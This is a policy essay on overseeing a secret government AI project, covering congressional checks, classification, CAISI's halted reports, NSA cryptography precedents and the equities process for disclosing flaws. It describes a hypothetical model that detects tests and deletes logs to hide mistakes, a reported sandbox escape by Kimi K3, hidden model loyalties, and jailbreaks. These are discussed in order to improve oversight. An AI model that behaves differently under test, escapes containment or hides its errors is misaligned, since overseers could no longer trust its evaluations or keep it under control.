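Surveillance abuses have repeatedly come out because a person with access told somebody, which supports one step in this reasoning. The formula used to estimate the risk of leaks also gives a rough idea of how much this check depends on how many people know. At Grimes's highest estimate of the yearly risk per person, an abuse known to 500 people has a 71 percent chance of coming out within ten years. If AI lets 25 people do the same work, the chance falls to 6 percent. The exact figures deserve little trust, but it is hard to dispute that the small teams and tight compartments that protect against spies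 would also help keep misconduct hidden.

AI could also help the overseers. Human auditors now review samples of an agency's searches, but a model could review every search and flag the unusual ones. This would help only if the overseers controlled the model, or could at least test it, because a project's own model might have the same hidden loyalties they were looking for.

### Congress in 2026 and after the election

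Congress enacted little in 2026 that directly affects intelligence agencies' work on AI. February's spending law required the Treasury to report within 270 days on its use of AI in areas including intelligence gathering, according to Mondaq's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions In Five-Bill Spending Package* (2026). That report goes to the committees that control spending and covers using AI rather than building it.

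The House and Senate intelligence committees have proposed more oversight in their bills for the 2027 fiscal year. The Senate committee approved its version by 14 votes to 3, and JNS's *Senate panel advances Intelligence Authorization Act* reports that it would expand oversight of how the agencies use AI. The House version would write the NSA's AI security centre into law, pay for much wider access to frontier models, and create a chief AI officer for the intelligence community. ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (2026) says the House bill would also forbid agencies to conceal financial information from the intelligence committees and strengthen the intelligence community's inspector general. Access to financial information matters for AI because a large training run is easier to detect by checking budgets than by inspecting laboratories.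 Committee approval does not make either bill law, and a bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends has to be reintroduced.

Congress can also let surveillance powers expire. It did so with Section 702 on 14 June, after the president tied renewal to an unrelated bill on voter identification, according to *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?*, an opinion article in The Bulwark. The article, by someone who helped write the 2004 law that reorganised US intelligence, called Congress absent and criticised Trump for installing an acting director of national intelligence with no national security background and no Senate hearing.

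Jay Clayton has since taken the post, and his second job as head of the White House task force on AI complicates oversight. The intelligence committees can question him about the agencies, but he may decline to answer questions about the task force, because presidents of both parties have often refused to let White House advisers testify.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). Outlook India's *A Third Impeachment?* (2026) reports that they will hold at least 258 of the 435 House seats and 56 in the Senate, counting two independents, when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then chair the intelligence committees, set their hearings and decide on subpoenas. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) names Jim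 Himes as the committee's senior Democrat. He is an obvious candidate for the House chair, but the new speaker will choose. Himes wants the NSA to have early access to powerful models, so a Democratic chair would not necessarily reduce the agency's role.

The new majority will find it easier to ask questions than to change the law. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which leaves Democrats 32 votes short in the House and 11 in the Senate. They also cannot refill the privacy board, because the president nominates its members. Their best chance is to attach reporting requirements to bills that Trump needs, such as the annual spending bills. Other investigations may leave them less time for AI. NPR names the Justice Department, Homeland Security and the president's business interests as likely subjects.

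### Checks a statute could add

Congress could require much of what is missing, and some of it would cost little secrecy.

| Check | What it would bring to light | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly public report on models tested, designated and delayed | Favouritism in how the NSA treats companies | Low: rivals learn how much testing goes on |
| Notice to both full committees at set points in training | Dangerous results that leaders would rather keep to themselves | Moderate: dozens more people follow the project |
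| Cleared engineers on the committees' staff | Misleading technical answers | Moderate: these people can explain what they see |
| An auditor with access to every compartment | Hidden loyalties and faults that no single team can see | High: one office sees almost everything |
| A log of each use of the model, with a copy outside the project | Use against political opponents | High: the log shows targets and methods |
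| Wider protection for whistleblowers | Safety worries that break no law | Low, if reports stay among cleared people |
| An expiry date | Whether the project is worth continuing | Moderate: renewal needs a public argument |

The public report should also name the officials in charge, because even unclassified facts can disappear from public view. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the Pentagon's main AI office had cut the list of leaders on its website to two. Spokespeople would not confirm who ran Maven Smart System, the software that commanders use to follow a battle. Publishing the names would tell foreign spies very little, and Congress needs the names to know whom to call.

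Notices to Congress could be modeled on the reports that Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical teams to send their leaders. Growth in effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more chips, would trigger some of these reports. Her paper cites company frameworks that call for new tests at every twofold, fourfold or sixfold increase. With those thresholds, a hundredfold increase would trigger six, three or two reports, respectively. The twofold threshold seems right for a secret project, since nobody outside could otherwise notice a jump in ability.

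The hardest choice is who should audit the project. Hastings-Woodhouse wants specialised internal auditors in addition to the government's usual ones, and a separate team to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. The auditors' access to every compartment would make them, like the project's safety staff, prime targets for foreign spies. Congress could limit the damage from spying by keeping the audit office small and having it work only on the project's machines. The CIA case suggests that project staff should not be allowed to monitor what the auditors do on those machines, so a third body would have to guard the auditors against spies. The law should also let the president remove the chief auditor only for stated cause, though the courts may not uphold such a limit.

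Hastings-Woodhouse would relax one law's current requirement that a whistleblower's disclosure show a "substantial and specific danger". Whistleblowers would need only a reasonable belief that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. That would cover a researcher who suspects deception but cannot prove it. The project would have to spend time on more mistaken warnings, but those warnings would not expose its secrets.

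Forethought's paper suggests limits on use as well as on secrecy. It recommends that no one person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that the armed forces buy their AI systems from several suppliers. A law could also require two officials from different agencies to approve any use of the project's model on Americans' data, and the outside log would show whether both had approved it.

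An expiry date would force the agency to defend the project in public every few years. The telephone-records law was due to expire in 2015, which gave Congress the deadline it needed to end bulk collection. But a programme can also end for reasons unrelated to its merits, as Section 702 did when it lapsed in 2026. For an AI project, the statute would have to specify who takes custody of the weights when its authority expires.

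## Would safety findings reach outside researchers?

Inspectors and congressional committees might learn that a secret AI project has a dangerous fault, but most of the people who could help fix it work at companies, universities and testing institutes. They would need enough detail about the finding to check it on their own models.

### One finding, three routes

The International AI Safety Report (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, warns that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour. Suppose a researcher measures this in a new model by giving it 1,000 office tasks, each with a chance to hide a mistake by deleting a log. Half look like tests, with invented company names and unusually tidy files, and half look like real work. The model deletes the log in 5 of the 500 test-like tasks and 60 of the 500 realistic ones. The researcher finds a signal inside the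 model that rises when the model seems to detect a test. When she suppresses the signal, the difference disappears.

Other developers need to hear about the researcher's finding soon, because their own safety tests may be falsely reassuring. They could try her method on their own models if they had her tasks and scoring rules. They would also need access to her model to check her original result, and its weights to check the work on the internal signal.

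If the researcher who makes a safety finding works at a company, its executives decide whether to publish it. The government normally can't block publication by classifying the result. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order that sets the classification rules, covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Nuclear weapons design is an exception because the Atomic Energy Act can make it secret as soon as anyone works it out. No such law exists for AI.

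The company will probably withhold details of its training data and rewards to keep them from competitors. It may also hold back most of the tasks, since published text tends to end up in training data and the next model might learn to recognise them. Once the model is released, anyone who can buy access can try similar tasks on it. The company could also publish nothing.

Even when a company publishes safety findings, outsiders may be unable to check the most important claims. In April 2026 Britain's AISI needed only six hours of expert work to find a "universal jailbreak" that got past the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had to take the company's word for it.

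Now suppose the researcher works at CAISI, which received the model under a voluntary agreement. The company's confidentiality terms limit what she can publish, and her superiors in the Commerce Department or the White House can stop her publishing anything. A paper on deception would not be ruled out by its subject, since CAISI published a write-up in December 2025 on how models cheat in tests of AI agents, according to NIST. But under the remit on the centre's own web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, so she might have trouble getting staff time for such a paper. Its newest agreements, signed in 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, also allow testing in classified settings, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access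 to AI models*, so a civilian tester can end up with results she may not publish.

To fully repeat CAISI's work, outsiders need access to both the model and the tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model from a Chinese company and relies largely on public tests, so anyone with enough chips can download the model and check those scores. But CAISI keeps private its questions on sensitive biology and its test of whether attackers can hijack the model. It also compared GLM-5.2 with versions of American models that had some safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers can't get these versions, so they can't fully repeat even the public tests on them.

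In a classified project, neither the researcher nor her manager could decide to publish. Staff follow a classification guide, written in advance, that sets the level of secrecy for each kind of result. The guide would probably classify information about any weakness in the project's models. Even if an official declassified the finding, reviewers might remove everything that would help anyone measure the behavior. She might then be able to say only that some models behave differently when they detect a test, which outsiders already know.

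| Route | Who may release the finding | What they are likely to remove | Who can repeat the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | The company's executives | Training details and most of the tasks | Customers can try similar tasks; only the company can study the internal signal, unless it releases the weights |
| Civilian testing centre | The centre, within its agreement with the company, if its superiors allow it | The company's secrets and dangerous test questions | Anyone, if the tests and the weights are public; otherwise the company and other official testers |
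| Classified project | An official who can declassify it, then the reviewers | The model's name, the numbers, the tasks and the internal signal | Cleared staff in the right compartment |

### What the classification rules allow

Under Executive Order 13526, an official can classify information only if it falls into one of eight categories and the official can describe the damage its release could do to national security. Two of the categories easily fit AI findings: scientific or technological matters relating to national security, and weaknesses in systems that national security depends on. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the official should leave the information unclassified.

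The order also forbids officials from classifying information to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error", prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. An official could not, for example, lawfully classify a finding that the project had accidentally built a deceptive model just to hide the mistake. But because these bans concern only the official's purpose, an embarrassing result can still be secret if there is also a proper reason for secrecy. There nearly always would be, because a foreign service could use a known fault to make the model misbehave.

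Outsiders struggle to judge such reasons. In 1948 a B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia, killing nine people. Three widows sued, and the Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, saying that disclosure would harm national security. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1953 without reading the report. A declassified copy that a victim's daughter found in 2000 described an engine fire and neglected maintenance but gave no details of the secret equipment. The courts still rejected the families' claim of fraud, because facts about the aircraft might have helped an enemy at the time. The case concerned the government's privilege to withhold evidence rather than the classification order, but a court reviewing an AI project's secrets would face the same problem.

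Cleared staff can challenge a classification, and if the agency refuses to change it, they can appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. Members of the public can also request a declassification review, but they have to describe the document well enough for the agency to find it, which few researchers could do for a finding they have never heard of. Officials must also set a date or event for declassification, usually within ten years and at most 25. Even ten years is too long for AI safety findings, since the affected models will probably be obsolete by then.

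Partial release is more promising. The order tells officials to mark which paragraphs of a document are secret and, if the secret part is small, to put it in a separate annex where practical. Congress also uses classified annexes. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report of about 50 pages on Chinese AI models in November, with a classified annex. In an August letter from the U.S. Senate (2026), lawmakers asked the administration to explain how it limits access to advanced models and requested an unclassified reply "with a classified annex if necessary".

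A useful partial release of the test-detection finding would explain how the researcher designed the experiment, give both rates and include a few sample tasks. It could leave out the model's name and most of the tasks. Other developers could then look for the same fault in their own models, which is more urgent than checking her numbers. However, no rule requires reviewers to leave in enough detail for developers to do this.

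### The halt to CAISI's reports

The June 2026 order, as printed in the Federal Register, tells the Treasury, the defence department and Homeland Security to share assessments together with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The only decision it reserves for the NSA's director is which models count as covered. The Office of Senator Budd took the order to mean that the director also decides when to share, which goes further than the text. The Treasury could therefore argue for telling researchers about a result that the NSA wanted to withhold, though the order doesn't specify whose view would prevail.

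The clearest evidence on publication in 2026 comes from CAISI. In June, White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out the order, according to unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. They had also told it to remove an announcement about its work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. Hickok sees the halt as the order's secrecy spreading to a civilian body. The timing supports her view, but the report does not mention the NSA, and no public evidence suggests that the agency requested the halt. The White House made the decision and could give any department the same instruction.

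The halt was not total. CAISI (2026) released its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and they updated it in August. The Associated Press's November report that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" was therefore too sweeping for the whole period since June. It may well be right about the autumn, since no later test report is known, and in late November the centre's web page still showed the GLM-5.2 assessment under its news.

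Both July reports assess Chinese models and include American models only for comparison. The centre's earlier publications, as listed by NIST, include joint pre-release tests with its British counterpart, which in late 2024 covered models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The GLM-5.2 assessment names the American models. On ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent. The text on Kimi K3 refers only to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". On average these completed 28.5 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while Kimi K3 reached step 17.

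In September 2025 CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did (NIST, 2025), but the GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on propaganda or censorship. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department in August whether it would test for this in future. He pointed out that the administration's AI plan had told CAISI to publish such evaluations "as appropriate". A testing body can thus drop a topic while it continues to publish, and readers will notice only if they remember the earlier reports.

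The White House has since planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House in October, where they would report to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The move would also put those officials under the man who had reportedly helped halt the centre's reports.

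Researchers elsewhere have filled part of the gap. In July, UK AISI published results on the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Khanna's letter cites an outside researcher who reported in August that Kimi K3 had escaped from a testing environment and reached the open internet, which the joint assessment does not mention. The researcher did not need the US government's permission to test the model or publish the finding, but would have needed it for both if an agency had owned the model.

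### The NSA and public cryptography

The closest precedent for secret AI safety research is cryptography, where the NSA has known things that academic researchers needed and has had to decide how much to tell them.

In the early 1970s the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, wanted a cipher to protect unclassified government data. IBM offered one, and the NSA helped revise it. IBM and the NSA both knew of an attack that was not yet public, now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in chosen ways, then looks for clues to the secret key in how those differences change. IBM designed the cipher's substitution tables, which replace short patterns of bits with others, to resist this attack. According to an NSA history, the agency worked with IBM to strengthen the tables. After talks with the NSA, IBM kept the reasons for its design secret.

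According to the same history, the NSA also pushed for a shorter key. It wanted 48 bits, IBM wanted 64, and they settled on 56. Each bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, so going from 64 to 56 cut that number by a factor of 256. The government adopted the cipher in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two cryptographers then at Stanford, warned that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found one in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

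Many outsiders were right about the key but also suspected, wrongly, that the tables hid a back door. The Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack around 1990 and found that the standard resisted it remarkably well. IBM's Don Coppersmith explained why in 1994, about twenty years after the design. During those years the public had a stronger cipher without knowing what made it strong, and other designers repeated mistakes that IBM had avoided. FEAL, a cipher that the Japanese company NTT published in 1987, turned out to be very weak against the same attack. An agency could do something similar in AI by quietly getting one company to correct its training method while every other developer kept using the faulty one.

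The NSA was less successful at controlling what academics published. In July 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, warned an engineers' association that sharing cryptography papers with foreigners could break arms export rules. The agency said he had acted on his own. Hellman still spoke at a conference that October, and he presented his students' work himself because Stanford's lawyers thought the students would have more trouble defending themselves in court. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and withdrew it after protests.

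The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a compromise. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, and authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers took part and others ignored the scheme, and public research in the field kept growing.

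Cryptographers could refuse to submit their papers because their research required little more than paper and an ordinary computer. GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography first and kept it secret, but Hellman and others found it anyway. Researchers who study frontier models depend on whoever holds the models. If an agency held them, it would not need to persuade researchers to submit their papers, because they could not do the research without its permission.

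A later case did much more damage to trust. In 2006 NIST published a standard for generating the random numbers from which computers make secret keys. One of its four methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical structure called an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on the curve by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible. The generator keeps a secret number s. In each round it outputs most of the digits that describe sQ and uses sP to make its next secret number.

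The danger is that the designer may have chosen P as a known multiple of Q, so that P = eQ. In that case

sP = s(eQ) = e(sQ)

Anyone who knows e can multiply one output by e to get the generator's next secret number, and use that to predict every later output. Each output omits 16 bits, so the attacker has to try 65,536 possibilities, which a computer does almost instantly.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in August 2007. They did not accuse anyone of knowing e, and outsiders had no way to find out whether anyone did. The method was still in the standard in September 2013, when newspapers reported, based on Edward Snowden's files, that the NSA had written the standard and guided it through approval. NIST then advised people to stop using the method and began removing it from the standard in 2014. The NSA has never confirmed that it knew e, though its research director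 wrote in 2015 that the agency should have stopped supporting the method as soon as researchers found the potential trapdoor.

Someone else seems to have used the same weakness. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper Networks discovered that an intruder had tampered with the software in some of its firewalls. Outside researchers found that the changes included a new value for Q. If the intruder had chosen that value so that they knew the matching e, they could read traffic that the firewalls encrypted.

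The Dual_EC_DRBG episode was still hurting the NSA's credibility in 2018. In 2013 the agency had published two ciphers for small devices, Simon and Speck, and it later asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to approve them. Experts from several countries, including allies such as Germany, Japan and Israel, objected, and some cited Dual_EC_DRBG. The NSA withdrew the weaker versions and explained more of its design choices, but the ISO committee rejected the ciphers in 2018 anyway. Nobody had published a practical attack on the full versions, so the committee may well have turned down two good ciphers. Distrust was not universal, since another ISO committee approved both that year for use in radio tags.

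The NSA behaved better than outsiders feared with the Data Encryption Standard's tables, but apparently worse than most of them had assumed with Dual_EC_DRBG. Outsiders could not tell at the time in either case because the agency withheld the reasons for its design. A secret AI project could lose trust in the same way. If it warned that a popular training method makes models deceptive but gave no evidence, foreign developers might suspect a trick to slow them down and ignore the warning even if it was true.

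### The equities process

The US government decides what to do with newly found software flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. It published the current rules in November 2017. "Equities" are the agencies' competing interests. The NSA is the secretariat, and the members include the CIA, the FBI and the departments of Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security. The table shows how the process works and what would change if the government used it for faults in AI models.

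| Step | For a software flaw | For a fault in an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | An agency reports a flaw that is new and not publicly known, and says whether it wants to disclose it | Staff may not think of odd behaviour as a flaw, so nobody may report it |
| Claims | Other agencies have five working days to say whether they have an interest and agree | CAISI has no seat of its own and would rely on the Commerce Department |
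| Decision | A board tries to agree and otherwise votes; an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council's staff and committees | The board would need people who understand how models are trained |
| Disclosure | The government tells the maker, within seven working days if possible | The fault may affect many developers' models, and none of them may know how to fix it |
| Keeping it secret | The board looks at the flaw again every year | A year is a long time when companies release new models every few months |

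The board weighs a flaw's value for spying, military operations and police work against how many people use the software, whether others are likely to find the flaw and whether the maker can fix it. The government may exclude some flaws from this review, such as those covered by an agreement with a foreign partner or contractor that restricts what it can disclose.

The published figures reveal little about how well the process works. In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that passed through its internal review. The rest included flaws that makers had fixed before the NSA told them and flaws it had kept secret for national security reasons. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which it had kept secret in earlier years. The public version of the report omits how many flaws it was still keeping secret, so outsiders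 cannot calculate the share it disclosed.

A percentage also gives every flaw the same weight. EternalBlue would count as one flaw, although attacks that used it caused billions of dollars in damage after the NSA lost control of it. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that NSA staff had debated whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft, but that the intelligence it brought in was extraordinary. One compared using it to "fishing with dynamite". The agency told Microsoft only after learning that EternalBlue had been stolen. Flaws in software that almost everyone uses are the most useful to spies and the most dangerous to leave open, so the process is likely to work worst for the flaws that most need to be reported.

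AI models could produce similar conflicts. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Suppose the NSA discovers a phrase that makes AI agents built on one of these models hand over their files, and both Chinese ministries and American hospitals use the model. If the agency publishes the phrase, it loses a way to spy on the ministries and also tells criminals how to attack the hospitals. If it keeps the phrase secret, the hospitals remain exposed without knowing it.

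The maker of ordinary software can usually send out a fix. Moonshot or Z.ai could retrain an open-weight model, but they could not replace the copies already downloaded. Faults can also carry over from one company's model to another's. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions found strings of characters that bypassed open models' safeguards, and some also worked on commercial models. Disclosing such a method in full could let attackers use it on many systems before anyone has a defence.

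The finding about test detection would be a much easier case, because attackers could do little with it and every developer could use it to improve their tests. A board that received it should vote to disclose it, but the present rules don't make it likely that anyone would submit it, because the process covers flaws that let someone break into or misuse a system. A version for AI would also have to cover unreliable tests and deceptive behaviour. Its board should decide separately whether to warn people about a fault and whether to publish how to trigger it. The hospitals could then stop using the model even if the phrase stayed secret.

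### What the NSA has published, and what nobody should

The NSA has also made a good deal of its own work public. In 2000 it released the source code for SELinux, a system that limits what each program on a Linux computer can access. Linux developers added it to the core of Linux in 2003, and it now helps protect Android phones. In 2019 the agency released Ghidra, a tool for taking programs apart to see how they work, which researchers use to study malicious software. In January 2020 it publicly took credit for reporting a serious Windows flaw to Microsoft. It also publishes security advice, including guidance for organisations that run AI systems.

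These cases show that people at the NSA can get useful technical work through review and released to the public. The source code matters most, because outsiders can check it instead of trusting the agency. But releasing SELinux or Ghidra did not expose a fault in a system the NSA relied on, and reporting the Windows flaw meant giving up one possible way into other people's computers. A report that the NSA's own AI model deceives testers would be much harder to release, and it has no close precedent.

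An open laboratory would also withhold some results. CAISI reports that GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biology questions more often than the American models it tested, but it doesn't publish the questions. British testers told the public that they had broken GPT-5.5's safeguards, but they didn't publish the method. Readers learn how serious each problem is but don't get the details needed to exploit it.

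Secrecy can also protect a test. On PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 60.7, a gap of 19 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a well-known public test, they scored 75.3 and 87.1, a gap of about 12. The two tests measure different skills, but a model may also do better on a public test because it has seen similar material in training. That is a good reason to keep some test questions secret, but not to hide the results, and other trusted testers should still be able to repeat the work.

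### Ways to get findings out

One remedy is to let outside researchers in. The US government already does this with JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who have advised it on secret technical questions since 1960. A few cleared AI researchers could rerun the log experiment on the project's model and tell the project's leaders if the result was wrong. But they could not tell their students or colleagues, and the project might want to review their later papers on related subjects. Some of the best researchers would refuse to join on those terms. Letting outsiders in makes the finding more likely to be correct but does little to spread it.

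Outside researchers could also write test code for the project to run on the secret model, and receive only approved results. A university researcher would not need a clearance or access to the weights to check whether the model deletes logs. CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for this kind of remote study, according to NIST. The agency would still decide which results to release, so it could withhold any it disliked.

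A deadline would make it harder for the project to withhold a finding. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Congress could require a secret AI project to release a usable account of each safety finding within 90 days unless a named senior official explains in writing why it can't. That explanation could go to the intelligence committees. Someone would then have to decide whether to release each finding, whereas today a finding can stay secret simply because nobody has asked for its release.

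Deadlines can slip, though. A 1992 law required agencies to release all their records on President Kennedy's assassination within 25 years unless the president certified that secrecy was still necessary. Most of the collection was public by the 2017 deadline, but Trump and then Biden postponed releasing many of the remaining documents. An AI project would probably follow the same pattern, releasing routine findings on time and the most serious ones late.

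The same law provides the best model for a separate publishing body. It created an independent board of five people, none of them serving officials, who could read the secret files and order agencies to release them. An agency that objected could appeal only to the president. Before it closed in 1998, the board voted on more than 27,000 documents previously released only in part. Its job was easier than judging new AI training methods would be, because the records were old. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre publishes a lot but has no comparable power to overrule the rest of GCHQ.

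An AI board would need scientists who can tell when a summary has lost the details that make it useful. It would also need its own legal basis, because the White House was able to stop most of CAISI's reports with an instruction. A board and a deadline would work best together, since the deadline would bring each finding to the board and the board could reject weak excuses for delay. For the test-detection finding, the board could order the release of the experiment's design, the two rates and a few sample tasks. The president could still block the release, but would have to do so in his own name.
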